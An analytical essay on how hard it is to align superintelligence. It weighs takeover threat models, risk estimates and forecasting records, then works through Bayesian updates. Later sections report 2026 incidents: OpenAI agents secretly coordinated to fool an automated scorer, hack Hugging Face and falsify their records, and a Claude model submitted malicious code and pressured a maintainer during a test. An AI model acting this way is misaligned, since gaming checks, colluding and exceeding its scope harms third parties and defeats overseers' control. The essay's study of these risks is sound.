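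Hubinger thinks the difficulty of alignment depends on how developers train the system. A model that only learns to predict text should remain a predictor, however large it grows. The danger comes from reinforcement learning on long tasks such as running a business, where a model does better by acquiring money and influence. In November 2025 he wrote that developers had done little training of this kind but were clearly moving towards it.

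In early 2024 he put the chance of catastrophe from such training at 20–25%. He gave a 10–15% chance that shorter reinforcement learning would bring out a misaligned character the model had picked up from its training text, and a 5–10% chance of misalignment from prediction alone. He has since lowered the last estimate to 1–5%. If these dangers are independent, the midpoints of the ranges, with the last one revised, imply about a 34% chance that at least one is catastrophic.

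Reed, who interviewed Irving for 80,000 Hours, raised another objection, which he attributed to Rohin Shah of DeepMind. If companies train models on tasks lasting a week or a month, taking over the world will never be a winning strategy during training, so models won't learn it. Irving called this "a completely wrong argument", because a plan that takes years can consist of steps that each take less than a week. A model that had learned to plan, complete week-long tasks and correct its own mistakes might be able to combine these steps into a takeover, though this doesn't explain why it would attempt one. Irving considers instrumental convergence basically right, and says it is unclear whether a model would choose to cause a large disaster.

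### There may be no second try

Engineers usually make technology safe by fixing what goes wrong. MIRI argues that this won't work for superintelligence, because many of its problems don't appear in weaker systems and a serious failure could leave nobody to fix it. Developers would therefore have to get many things right on the first critical try.

Christiano agrees that there may be only one critical try, but he thinks people can learn from experiments beforehand. For instance, they can study small models that deceive their trainers and test ways to prevent the deception. He also doesn't expect a sudden jump in intelligence that training has done nothing to prepare a system for, because developers can keep training it as it becomes more capable. He worries that companies can sell useful products without solving alignment, so nothing forces them to learn from the experiments.

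In the comments on *The Problem*, a defender of the premise compares AI to a dragon raised in a city. Experience with the baby dragon helps only if it carries over to an adult that could burn the city down, and nobody can test that safely, whether the dragon takes a day or a decade to grow up. A critic replies that a change of conditions is no reason by itself to expect failure, since a machine built in America usually works in Australia, and that anyone who expects failure has to say which differences matter and why.

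The defender then imagined two dozen differences between AIs that people can safely test and AIs that could kill them. Developers notice twelve in advance and think of six more. If each of the remaining six has an independent 10% chance of causing a disaster, the overall risk is 47%, but it falls to 6% if each has a 1% chance. The analogy gives no way to tell which figure is closer. The critic thought the most important difference was whether the AI was already working against its developers. If it was, it would behave well until it was strong enough to win, so good test results would mean little. Otherwise, the results should carry over much better.

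The risk of an AI takeover also depends on how fast AI progresses. One commenter thought a takeover would be about a third as likely if people had three years with AIs near the human level before much stronger ones arrived. That would lower MIRI's figure of 90% to about 30%.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, expect much more time than that. In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, they argue that AI will spread through the economy over decades, as electricity did, because organisations and laws change slowly. They expect businesses to give a system control over important decisions only after it has proved reliable on less important ones. People could also limit what systems may do, monitor them and keep ways to shut them off, which would help even if nobody had solved alignment.

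This is a strong objection to any scenario in which an AI needs to control hospitals, armies or power grids before it can do great harm. It is weaker for AI used inside the laboratories that develop it, which can adopt it without waiting for the rest of the economy. A misaligned model that helps to design its successor might pass on its own goals without trying to seize power itself. A track record on less important tasks is also poor evidence about a system that behaves well to gain trust. Narayanan and Kapoor's proposals would still make it harder for such a system to do harm.

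### Current institutions are not up to the task

In August 2026, Yudkowsky debated Irving, who was by then chief scientist of Resolution, a new organisation that works on aligning superintelligence. According to *Transcript* (gustaf, 2026), each began by stating beliefs he suspected the other would reject, while the other raised or lowered a hand to show how much he disagreed. Yudkowsky said he expected aligning superintelligence to be "kind of beyond the reach of current human institutions or their close neighbors", and Irving indicated strong disagreement.

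Irving describes the companies' plans as a mix of training models to have good character, using models to help supervise other models, and watching closely for bad behaviour. He told 80,000 Hours that this could work, but that nobody has a strong argument that it will. All the evidence comes from systems that are not yet superhuman, and he expects a "phase shift" once people can no longer understand what the systems are doing.

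The difficulty of alignment depends heavily on how much AI can help with the research. Christiano argued in 2022 that by the time AI can double the pace of AI research, it should also be able to greatly speed up alignment work. People would have to check the results, but he argued that in almost every field checking a solution is much easier than finding one. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that an AI able to solve the problem would have to be smarter than the best human researchers, and that nobody could trust such an AI before solving alignment. Their reply is weaker if the work divides into tasks that less capable systems can do and people can check.

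An experiment that Beth Barnes ran at OpenAI shows how checking can fail. She had pairs of people debate the answers to physics problems in front of a judge who didn't know the subject. Honest debaters were supposed to win by exposing the flaws in false arguments. But a dishonest debater could make an argument so complicated that neither side could find its flaw, then challenge the opponent to point it out. Barnes had fixed several earlier weaknesses in the method but couldn't fix this one, and Irving says there is still no good solution. The debaters were human, so the result doesn't show how AIs would perform, but Irving sees no reason to think greater intelligence alone would remove the problem.

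Christiano also questions Yudkowsky's evidence. Yudkowsky bases much of his confidence on his own experience working on alignment, but few people had worked on the problem by 2022, so their failures were weak evidence of what a large research field could do. Christiano concluded that people mostly didn't know how hard alignment was. Four years later he is still uncertain, but the danger seems closer to him. In Patel (2026), *Paul Christiano*, he says that the companies' security is too weak and that their ways of assessing risk are probably not mature enough for them to notice when things start to go wrong.

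Patel also reports that Christiano thinks no single current approach has a better than even chance of letting people control superintelligence. The overall odds could still be good. If three approaches each had a 40% chance of working and their failures were independent, there would be a 78% chance that at least one works. Their failures probably wouldn't be independent, because methods that rely on people judging a model's work could all fail once people can no longer judge it.

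### From losing control to extinction

Even if all four premises are true, it doesn't follow that everyone dies. Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, accepts that AI is already doing real harm and that superintelligence will presumably arrive eventually. But he says someone still has to explain how a hostile superintelligence would kill every human, and that he has never seen a sophisticated attempt at an explanation. He thinks the pessimists underestimate people and know little about war.

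Pinker (2026), in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, attacks one attempt at such an explanation. He begins with a passage from *AI 2027*, a forecast that Alexander co-wrote. In its darker ending, an AI secretly infects most of humanity with a dozen biological weapons, triggers them all at once and uses drones to hunt down the survivors. Any story this detailed is unlikely to come true exactly, so its strangeness is weak evidence against the general claim that an AI could do something comparable.

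Pessimists often answer that people can predict that Stockfish will beat them without predicting its moves. That is a fair reply to a demand for details, but chess has fixed rules and Stockfish has a long record of beating people, whereas there is no record of wars between humans and machines. A system might also take power and leave many people alive. Christiano's claim that there is a good chance of AI "irreversibly disempowering humanity" is therefore weaker than the claim that everyone will die.

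### Who is in the minority

Near-certain extinction and confident dismissal are both contrarian views in some groups, but not always in the same ones.

| Group | Evidence | Near-certain extinction | Confident dismissal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine-learning researchers | Median of 5% and mean of 16.2% for extinction or a similar loss of power (2023) | Clearly contrarian | Contrarian, though probably less so |
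| Alignment researchers | Statements ranging from "basically solved" to above 90% | Probably contrarian | Probably contrarian |
| Laboratory staff | Public statements of serious concern | Probably contrarian | Hard to judge |
| Superforecasters | Median of 0.38% for extinction caused by AI by 2100 (2022) | Clearly contrarian | Close to the usual view |
| General public | Median of 35% for a much smaller AI disaster by 2050 | Contrarian for extinction by 2050 | Hard to judge |

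At most 18% of the machine-learning researchers can have answered 90% or higher, because a larger share would by itself have pushed the mean above 16.2%. The true share must be lower, since the other answers also count towards the mean. Dismissing the risk is not the norm either. In the survey by Grace and colleagues, between 38% and 51% of respondents, depending on the wording, gave at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as extinction. A majority also thought alignment was harder than other problems in AI. But the survey dates from October 2023, and AI has changed a lot since then.

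There is less evidence about what alignment researchers believe. In 2021 Rob Bensinger of MIRI surveyed people working on long-term risks from AI. The median respondent gave a 30% chance that AI systems failing to do what people intended would destroy most of the future's value. Only 44 people replied, and people who expect alignment to be easy are less likely to work on it. Even so, the median was far below the estimates of MIRI's leaders.

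Staff at AI labs have mostly given their views individually. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, wrote that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that executives tone this down in public. Hubinger agreed that the fear was sincere, put the risk above 10% within ten years, and said that Anthropic didn't yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Marcus, who quotes both, takes their statements as good evidence of what people at the companies think, but doubts that those people know much about the world beyond their technical work. The statements also can't show how common the fear is, because staff who aren't afraid have less reason to post about it.

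Opinion polls often ask people how worried they are, and the answers can't be converted into probabilities. Someone who gives extinction a 2% chance and someone who gives it 90% might both say they are very worried. The public's median of 35% in the Forecasting Research Institute's poll is a probability, but it covers any AI disaster that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050. Extinction would count as such a disaster, so someone who answered 35% can't consistently give extinction by 2050 a higher probability.

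Deadlines can make people seem to disagree more than they do. In the full title of his article, Marcus claims that AI won't kill all humans "by 2030". If Hubinger's risk were exactly 10% and spread evenly over the ten years, about a third of it, or roughly 3%, would fall before 2030, so he too would expect Marcus to be right.

### A serious risk is not a near certainty

Small differences over the premises can produce very different conclusions. Extinction by the route MIRI describes requires its four premises to be true and the loss of control to kill everyone. If someone gives each of these five steps an 80% chance, assuming the earlier ones have happened, the chance of extinction by this route is 33%. At 50% per step it is 3%, and reaching 90% requires being about 98% sure of every step. These figures are minimums for the overall chance of extinction, since there may be other routes. But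 Christiano points out that there are several independent ways for alignment to succeed, and each makes it harder to be 98% sure that institutions will fail.

MIRI cites a statement from the Center for AI Safety that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Many leading researchers signed it, including Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. But someone who thinks the risk is 2% could honestly sign it, so the signatures are evidence for a serious risk, not for MIRI's 90%. MIRI also quotes two estimates from Hinton, neither of them close to 90%. In one he calls 10% over 20 years a reasonable number, and in the other he says he actually thinks the risk is above 50%. The higher figure is his own judgment, and he usually gives a lower one to allow for people who disagree with him.

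Conversely, showing that extinction isn't almost certain doesn't show that it is very unlikely. Alexander has put the probability between one in five and one in three, so he rejects both MIRI's estimate and Pinker's scepticism. Christiano told Patel that the risk of an AI takeover within the next year was closer to 10% than to 1%, and well above 10% if developers went ahead at full speed. He put the chance of superintelligence in that year at about one in three if they didn't slow down. If a takeover requires superintelligence, his estimates imply that superintelligence developed at full speed would lead to a takeover more than about 30% of the time.

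People who reject near-certain doom may still want much of what pessimists want. Irving strongly disagrees with Yudkowsky about whether institutions can align superintelligence, but he answered "Now" when 80,000 Hours asked him when AI developers should slow down.

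## What the rival camps on alignment predicted and what happened

Nobody can settle the dispute over aligning superintelligence yet, because no superintelligence exists. But both sides have made forecasts about AI for more than twenty years, and many have come true or failed. Most were about what AI would be able to do. There was much less evidence about whether AI would do what people intend until July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into another company's systems.

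### Garfinkel's case against special deference

By 2022 Yudkowsky was saying publicly that misaligned AI was almost certain to kill everyone. Ben Garfinkel, who works on AI governance, worried that newcomers were adopting this estimate because of who held it. In *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* (2022), he agrees that the risk deserves extremely serious attention but argues that Yudkowsky's estimate deserves no more weight than that of any other smart person who has thought about the subject for a long time. As evidence, he lists past forecasts by Yudkowsky.

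The oldest forecast is from 1999, when Yudkowsky was about twenty. He expected transformative nanotechnology "no later than 2010" and thought it would wipe out humanity by default. Garfinkel believes this was a large part of why the institute that became MIRI was founded. The institute at first hoped to build a superintelligence in time to manage the danger. Garfinkel thinks the forecast is informative despite its age because it resembles Yudkowsky's present view. In both cases, Yudkowsky is unusually confident that a new technology will soon kill everyone.

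In 2001 Yudkowsky apparently believed that his small team could build an AI that would surpass humans between 2005 and 2020, "probably around 2008 or 2010". His institute also worked on Flare, a new programming language for this purpose. Garfinkel thinks the technical writing from this period has been of little clear use to AI development, though he admits that he hasn't properly read some of it.

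The 2008 debate between Yudkowsky and Hanson is closer to today's dispute. Yudkowsky described his usual scenario as "a brain in a box in a basement". A small team would find a few deep insights and use them to write an AI that could improve its own code and become vastly more capable without much computing power. When Hanson pressed him on the size of the jump, Yudkowsky suggested that economic output could plausibly grow by a factor of 10²⁰ in not much more than a week, once the AI had nanotechnology. Two of his reasons were that a small difference in brain design seems to separate people from chimpanzees and that a person's genetic information fits in less than a gigabyte. Hanson thought Yudkowsky was underrating computing power and "content", which roughly means data.

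Hanson's emphasis has held up better than Yudkowsky's on how people would get to advanced AI. The leading systems of 2026 depend on enormous amounts of computation and data, and they affected the economy well before any intelligence explosion of the kind Yudkowsky described. But neither of them foresaw deep learning. They also debated what happens once an AI can improve itself without much human help, and that question is still open.

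Whether Garfinkel's remaining examples count as mistakes depends more on whose arguments one accepts. Yudkowsky recalls putting the risk from AI at around 50% in the early 2010s. Garfinkel thinks the arguments of the time had gaps too large to support such a figure, but someone who finds those arguments sound won't see a mistake.

Garfinkel calls his examples "cherry-picked" and says a fuller survey would give a better impression of Yudkowsky's forecasting. He also thought there was about a 50% chance that he would eventually want to correct something in the essay. A list of misses can't provide a success rate, because the same five misses could come from six forecasts or from fifty.

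### Originality and calibration

Yudkowsky's defenders replied that on his website he disowns everything he wrote in 2001 or earlier, and that he presented the 2001 forecast as only a guess. A disowned forecast still belongs in a track record, but someone who has learned from the mistake is less likely to repeat it. Garfinkel had seen Yudkowsky write about his early errors, but not about what the failed nanotechnology forecast implied for his confidence about AI.

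Another defence was that anyone who breaks new ground will have a mixed record, while people who never make big claims have no record to attack. That is a good reason not to dismiss Yudkowsky for a few badly wrong predictions. But Lenat also made big claims and had a mixed record, and Cyc still failed. If pioneers have mixed records whether they are right or wrong, a mixed record is weak evidence either way.

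Garfinkel answered that being unusually original is different from being well calibrated. When someone is well calibrated, the things they give a 90% chance happen about 90% of the time. Suppose someone warns of ten neglected dangers, gives each a 90% chance, and is right about three. Listeners learned early about three real dangers, which could be very valuable, but they should treat that person's next 90% as closer to 30%. Likewise, Yudkowsky's arguments are worth studying because he is original, but that is a poor reason to adopt his probability.

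One critic of Garfinkel worried that scoring people's stated probabilities rewards those who move towards the consensus. Lewis had a similar concern when he asked people to report the credence they reach on their own judgment. If Yudkowsky's near certainty is a credence of that kind, outsiders should welcome his reporting it but combine it with other people's estimates.

Another commenter pointed out that Nate Soares joined the field much later and reached nearly the same conclusions. Someone replied that a person who disagreed would have been unlikely to become head of MIRI. Soares's agreement is still some evidence, since he could have found a flaw and left, but it is weaker evidence than agreement from someone MIRI had not selected.

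### The forecasts that did well

In late 2021 Yudkowsky and Christiano looked for a disagreement that events would settle within a few years, and found one about the International Mathematical Olympiad. *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (Christiano, 2022) records the terms. Yudkowsky gave at least a 16% chance that an AI would be capable of winning a gold medal by the end of 2025, while Christiano gave 8%. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025, and Christiano confirmed that he had lost the bet.

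The result was twice as probable under Yudkowsky's forecast as under Christiano's. Someone who had trusted the two equally, and had no other evidence, could now trust Yudkowsky twice as much as Christiano. Christiano called this "1 bit of epistemic credit". If no AI had succeeded, Christiano would have gained only about an eighth of a bit, because he had given failure a 92% chance and Yudkowsky had given it 84%.

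Even doubling the weight given to Yudkowsky's views is probably too much. Christiano suggested that observers do this but later withdrew the suggestion, and both men had thought about the question for at most a few hours. One commenter said a change of about 5% would be more reasonable. Christiano believed that most people working in deep learning would have given a probability above 16%, though he guessed that most academics in AI would have sided with him. If he was right, Yudkowsky's forecast was contrarian among academics but not among people working in deep learning.

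Luck also affected the result. According to Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025), models from Google and OpenAI each solved five of the six problems, just enough for gold. Those five were no harder than problems AI could already solve, while the sixth was much harder than anything an AI had solved. Christiano had separately given a 4% chance that an AI would solve a contest's hardest problem, and neither model solved it.

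Christiano had also said in advance that he expected a loss to raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to perhaps 40%, and of a sudden takeoff from 30% to perhaps 50%. These changes correspond to likelihood ratios of 2 and 2.3. He announced no change in his view of how hard alignment is, and the bet gave him little reason to change it.

Daniel Kokotajlo's forecasts have also done well. In 2021 he wrote a scenario of how AI would develop up to 2026, and *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (Williams, 2026) says it has "held up surprisingly well". A long scenario is harder to score than a bet, because its parts differ in importance and a reader can remember only the ones that came true. *AI 2027*, which Kokotajlo later wrote with others, contains some forecasts that are easier to check. It predicted that AI agents would score about 65% on a test of computer use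 by August 2025. *Checking in on AI-2027* reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 62% at the end of September.

The test changed in the meantime, and the new version raised one model's score by eight points and lowered another's by seven. A three-point miss therefore means little, but the forecast was clearly close. It concerned agents' abilities, while the scenario's darker ending also depends on their goals, and a good forecast of test scores is only weak evidence for that part.

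Progress has been gradual, which fits Christiano's predictions better than Yudkowsky's. *Reevaluating AGI Ruin in 2026* regrades a list of reasons for pessimism that Yudkowsky published in 2022. In the discussion of it, one participant thought Christiano's record was slightly better. Another, who had agreed with Christiano's predictions at the time, said that following MIRI's writing would have led to bad predictions.

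The regrading also notes that Yudkowsky expected many problems to appear after a sharp gain in capability, which had not happened. One of his defenders replied that the danger could jump even if capability rises smoothly, because a model only slightly better than the last might be the first that could hide its misbehaviour from its developers. If so, people would see gradual progress whether or not Yudkowsky is right, so that progress is weak evidence for either side. There would also be fewer ways to show that his view is wrong before it is too late.

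### Scoring the sceptics

Around 2008, Aaronson and most of his computer science colleagues thought Yudkowsky's worries were "comically premature". In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a post about Yudkowsky and Soares's book of that name, Aaronson (2025) writes that any empirically minded person should now be moving towards Yudkowsky's beliefs, and that he wishes he had done so earlier. He mentions that AI systems have already lied to people in pursuit of a goal and hacked the criteria used to evaluate them, as Yudkowsky warned decades ago. But he is much less confident of doom than Yudkowsky and Soares. He doubts that an AI's goals are as independent of its abilities as they think, and he suspects that practical bottlenecks would slow the takeover they describe.

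When a reader complained that science fiction was distracting people from today's problems, Aaronson imagined reasonable people in 2015 making the same complaint and asking to discuss Facebook's recommendation algorithm instead. They would have dismissed as ridiculous the scenarios in which AI writes college term papers and solves olympiad problems. AI systems now do both, so the view that discussing such scenarios was premature has done badly as a forecast of capabilities.

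The 2015 view that it was too early to work on alignment has done better as research advice. Another reader argued that the people of 2015 would have been right anyway, because nobody achieved anything significant on alignment with a ten-year head start, and most useful work requires an actual AI to study. Aaronson replied that in 2008 he used to ask the worriers what they wanted him to do, and that he still thinks it was a good question. He added that Yudkowsky's warnings may have sped up AI development, since the attention they attracted helped lead to the founding of DeepMind and OpenAI. Because of the early worry, at least some people knew the arguments when the systems arrived, though it is hard to say how much that helped.

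But Aaronson invented his reasonable people of 2015 and chose the topics on which they would look worst, which is no fairer to sceptics than Garfinkel's list is to Yudkowsky. Few of the real sceptics gave probabilities, so nobody can calculate their success rate. The groups that did give probabilities, including superforecasters, mostly underestimated AI, and so did Marcus when he suggested in 2022 that returns were diminishing. These misses are weak evidence about extinction, because accuracy in the 2022 tournament had almost no correlation with views on long-run risk.

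Sceptics can also improve their record easily by predicting what nearly everyone expects, as Marcus did with many of his forecasts for 2025. Pessimists are tempted to keep saying that disaster is imminent. *Consider chilling out in 2028* (Valentine, 2025) compares this to a Shepard tone, a sound that seems to rise forever without getting any higher. The essay proposes that people seriously reconsider their focus on doom if the situation in 2028 feels basically the same as it did in June 2025.

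Valentine admits to not knowing exactly how to define "basically", but setting a date in advance makes it harder to move the deadline unnoticed. AI capabilities in late 2026 already look very different from those in June 2025. That weakens the case for expecting a long wait, but it doesn't show that the focus on doom was right.

### Two incidents in 2026

OpenAI asked outside investigators to examine the July incident in which its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt spent a total of six days at OpenAI investigating for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, with help from Redwood Research (*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026). Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI limited their analysis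 to one week's events and did not know about the attack while it was happening.

In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Ajeya Cotra (2026) writes that she had expected only a few agents to escape separately and steal the answers to their tasks. Instead, the team found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had worked out how to exchange messages, and that about 700 of them had worked together on the attack. Most of those 700 wanted to learn how an automated scorer judged their work so that they could fool it. Some accepted failure on their own tasks to help the group. Agents also looked for ways to falsify the records of what they had done.

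In the same month, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that models in one of its cybersecurity tests had acted against real people outside the test. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (AISI, 2026) reports that in the worst case, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a software project and used fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. AISI says no real-world harm resulted. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) says the model went beyond the intended scope of the test in nine of 43 runs. AISI had deliberately left internet access on, and Anthropic's usual safeguards against cyberattacks were off.

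The model often reasoned that the people it was targeting were part of a simulation. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the test in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* and found that the model's justifications for this belief were invalid. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. These findings weaken the excuse that the model misunderstood its situation. They found similar results in other companies' models, though the problem was particularly prominent in Mythos 5. According to AISI, newer Claude models attacked less often but said more often that they were being tested, so the improvement may be smaller in real use.

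Pessimists saw the July attack as confirmation of their predictions. Mowshowitz (2026), in *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, describes it as "exactly what has been predicted", on more levels than he had thought possible. Yudkowsky and his allies deserve credit for the general prediction that capable systems would cheat, seek unauthorized access and hide what they were doing. But people who think alignment is workable had also warned about cheating. Christiano expected many different motives to lead capable systems to seek high scores. Cotra took the risk seriously and was still wrong about the scale, the methods and the agents' aims, which suggests those details weren't easy to foresee from the usual arguments.

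### Why the incidents point in one direction more than the other

How much the incidents should change anyone's mind depends on how probable they were under different views of alignment. Suppose there are three:

- Very hard: nobody will find a way to keep superintelligence under control in time. MIRI calls human extinction "the expected outcome" of building it with anything like current methods.
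- Hard but workable: current methods have serious flaws, but developers can probably fix them in time if they try hard enough.
- Mostly solved: current methods already make models do what developers intend, and will keep working with modest improvements.

The July attack is surprising if alignment is mostly solved, because hundreds of agents worked together for days on something their developer did not want. Defenders of this view can point out that the agents were doing hacking tasks, that OpenAI's containment failed, and that cheating on a test is very different from wanting to take over the world. They can also say that companies run so many agents that even a rare failure will happen somewhere, though this explains one bad agent better than it explains 700. But the 1,200 agents were the ones that had found the message board, so the share of all OpenAI's agents that would join such an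 attack could be far lower.

Serious incidents are likely at some point if alignment is hard but workable, because developers are still finding and fixing the flaws, and they are also likely if alignment is very hard. The incidents are therefore weak evidence for either view over the other. On some versions of the very hard view, the July attack is even slightly surprising, since a system that is biding its time should behave well until it can win. The agents in that attack left enough evidence for investigators to reconstruct what they had done.

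Cotra finds the incident more worrying, because the agents were trying to fool an automated scorer and might easily have hidden more from people if they had tried. To Cotra, it feels more than halfway to an AI takeover, and leading agents will probably be able to maintain a hidden operation inside an AI company within six months. That prediction is hard to test safely, but it has a date, which few warnings about alignment do.

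OpenAI failed to notice the attack as it happened, which supports the pessimists' low opinion of current institutions. But OpenAI then let outsiders investigate, and AISI reported on its own failure and tightened its security. A pessimist can reply that the institutions could learn from this attack only because nobody died. The July incidents don't show whether the same institutions would get a second chance with a superintelligence.

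*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026) reviews the year since the book appeared and includes both incidents. It describes groups of agents that coordinated to cheat and acquire resources, which are good examples of behaviour the book warned about. The book's central claim, though, is about what happens if someone builds a superintelligence, and nobody had done so by the time of the review.

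Williams separates the direction of AI progress from its speed and scale. Some people expect AI to automate AI research, produce superintelligence and transform the world within a few years. Williams thinks they have the direction right, and that the best sceptical arguments show at most that these changes will take longer and go less far. He therefore thinks even sceptics must take the possibility seriously when making collective decisions. These three predictions don't address whether people will stay in control. Someone could accept all of them and think alignment is mostly solved, or reject them and still worry about AI that develops much more slowly.

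### The signals in both camps

The eight signals from the earlier comparison of dissenters can also be applied here, though nobody has measured how informative they are. In the table, "critics" are people who reject near-certain doom, from Christiano, who sees a serious risk, to those who think alignment is mostly solved.

| Signal | Pessimists | Critics | What it supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mastery of the other side's case | Yudkowsky and Soares answer the common objections | Christiano knows the pessimists' arguments in detail | Neither side |
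| Specific forecasts that could fail | Good on AI capabilities in Kokotajlo's case; few with dates on alignment | Superforecasters gave numbers but underestimated AI | Fast progress |
| Results that improve with resources | Cotra found the July attack far more severe than earlier incidents | Newer Claude models attacked less in AISI's tests | Unclear |
| A working niche application | None for superintelligence | Current methods produce assistants that usually do as users ask | Alignment of today's models |
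| Opponents who grow more interested on inspection | Aaronson moved towards them | Christiano studied near-certain doom closely and rejected it | A serious risk, not near certainty |
| An explanation of the other side's error | Companies profit from optimism | Worried people choose to study the risk | Very little |
| Public correction of mistakes | Yudkowsky disowned his early work | Christiano conceded the olympiad bet | Honesty on both sides |
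| Personal cost | Some have spent their careers on the problem | So have some critics | Nothing |

Counting the rows would be a mistake because Aaronson's change of mind and the success of the capability forecasts both reflect the same rapid progress in AI, so they are not two independent reasons to believe the pessimists. The working application is also weak evidence about superintelligence, for the same reason that success at reading cheques was weak evidence about recognising cats.

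### A worked update

Suppose an outsider in early 2026 thought there was a 20% chance that alignment was very hard, 60% that it was hard but workable, and 20% that it was mostly solved. The outsider then considers three pieces of evidence. The percentages for each piece are assumptions about how probable it was under each view. For an incident, the percentage is the probability of any serious event of the same general kind, because the exact details were improbable under every view.

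| Evidence | Very hard | Hard but workable | Mostly solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| The OpenAI incident | 50% | 40% | 10% |
| The AISI incident, given the OpenAI one | 60% | 50% | 30% |
| Mostly good behaviour in everyday use, given both | 70% | 85% | 95% |
| All three together | 21% | 17% | 2.85% |

The AISI incident gets less extreme numbers because the two incidents probably share causes. Both involved capable models working on hacking tasks, and a flaw in the usual way of training such models could produce both.

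Multiplying each starting probability by the figure in the last row gives 0.042, 0.102 and 0.0057. Dividing each by their sum, 0.1497, gives new probabilities of 28% for very hard, 68% for hard but workable and 4% for mostly solved. The outsider has largely given up on the view that alignment is mostly solved, but most of that probability has moved to the view that it is hard but workable.

People with other starting points would end up elsewhere:

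| View before (very hard / workable / mostly solved) | View after |
|---|---|
| 20% / 60% / 20% | 28% / 68% / 4% |
| 10% / 40% / 50% | 20% / 66% / 14% |
| 90% / 9% / 1% | 92% / 7% / under 1% |

An optimist who began at 50% on the "mostly solved" view should drop to 14%, while a confident pessimist should barely move. This evidence does not account for the pessimist's starting 90%. The first outsider would need evidence with a likelihood ratio of 36 against the other two views combined to go from 20% to 90% on the "very hard" view, and the ratio here is about 1.6.

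The result depends most on the difference between the first two columns. If the OpenAI incident had an 80% chance under the very hard view instead of 50%, the first outsider would end at 38% rather than 28%. Anyone who argues from these events that doom is nearly certain has to explain why developers would so rarely have had such an incident by 2026 if the problem were workable.

The overall danger also depends on how likely catastrophe is under each view. If the chance is 95% when alignment is very hard, 10% when it is workable and 1% when it is mostly solved, the first outsider's estimate of catastrophe rises from about 25% to about 34%. That is a large increase, and about a fifth of the new total comes from the middle view, under which people probably succeed.
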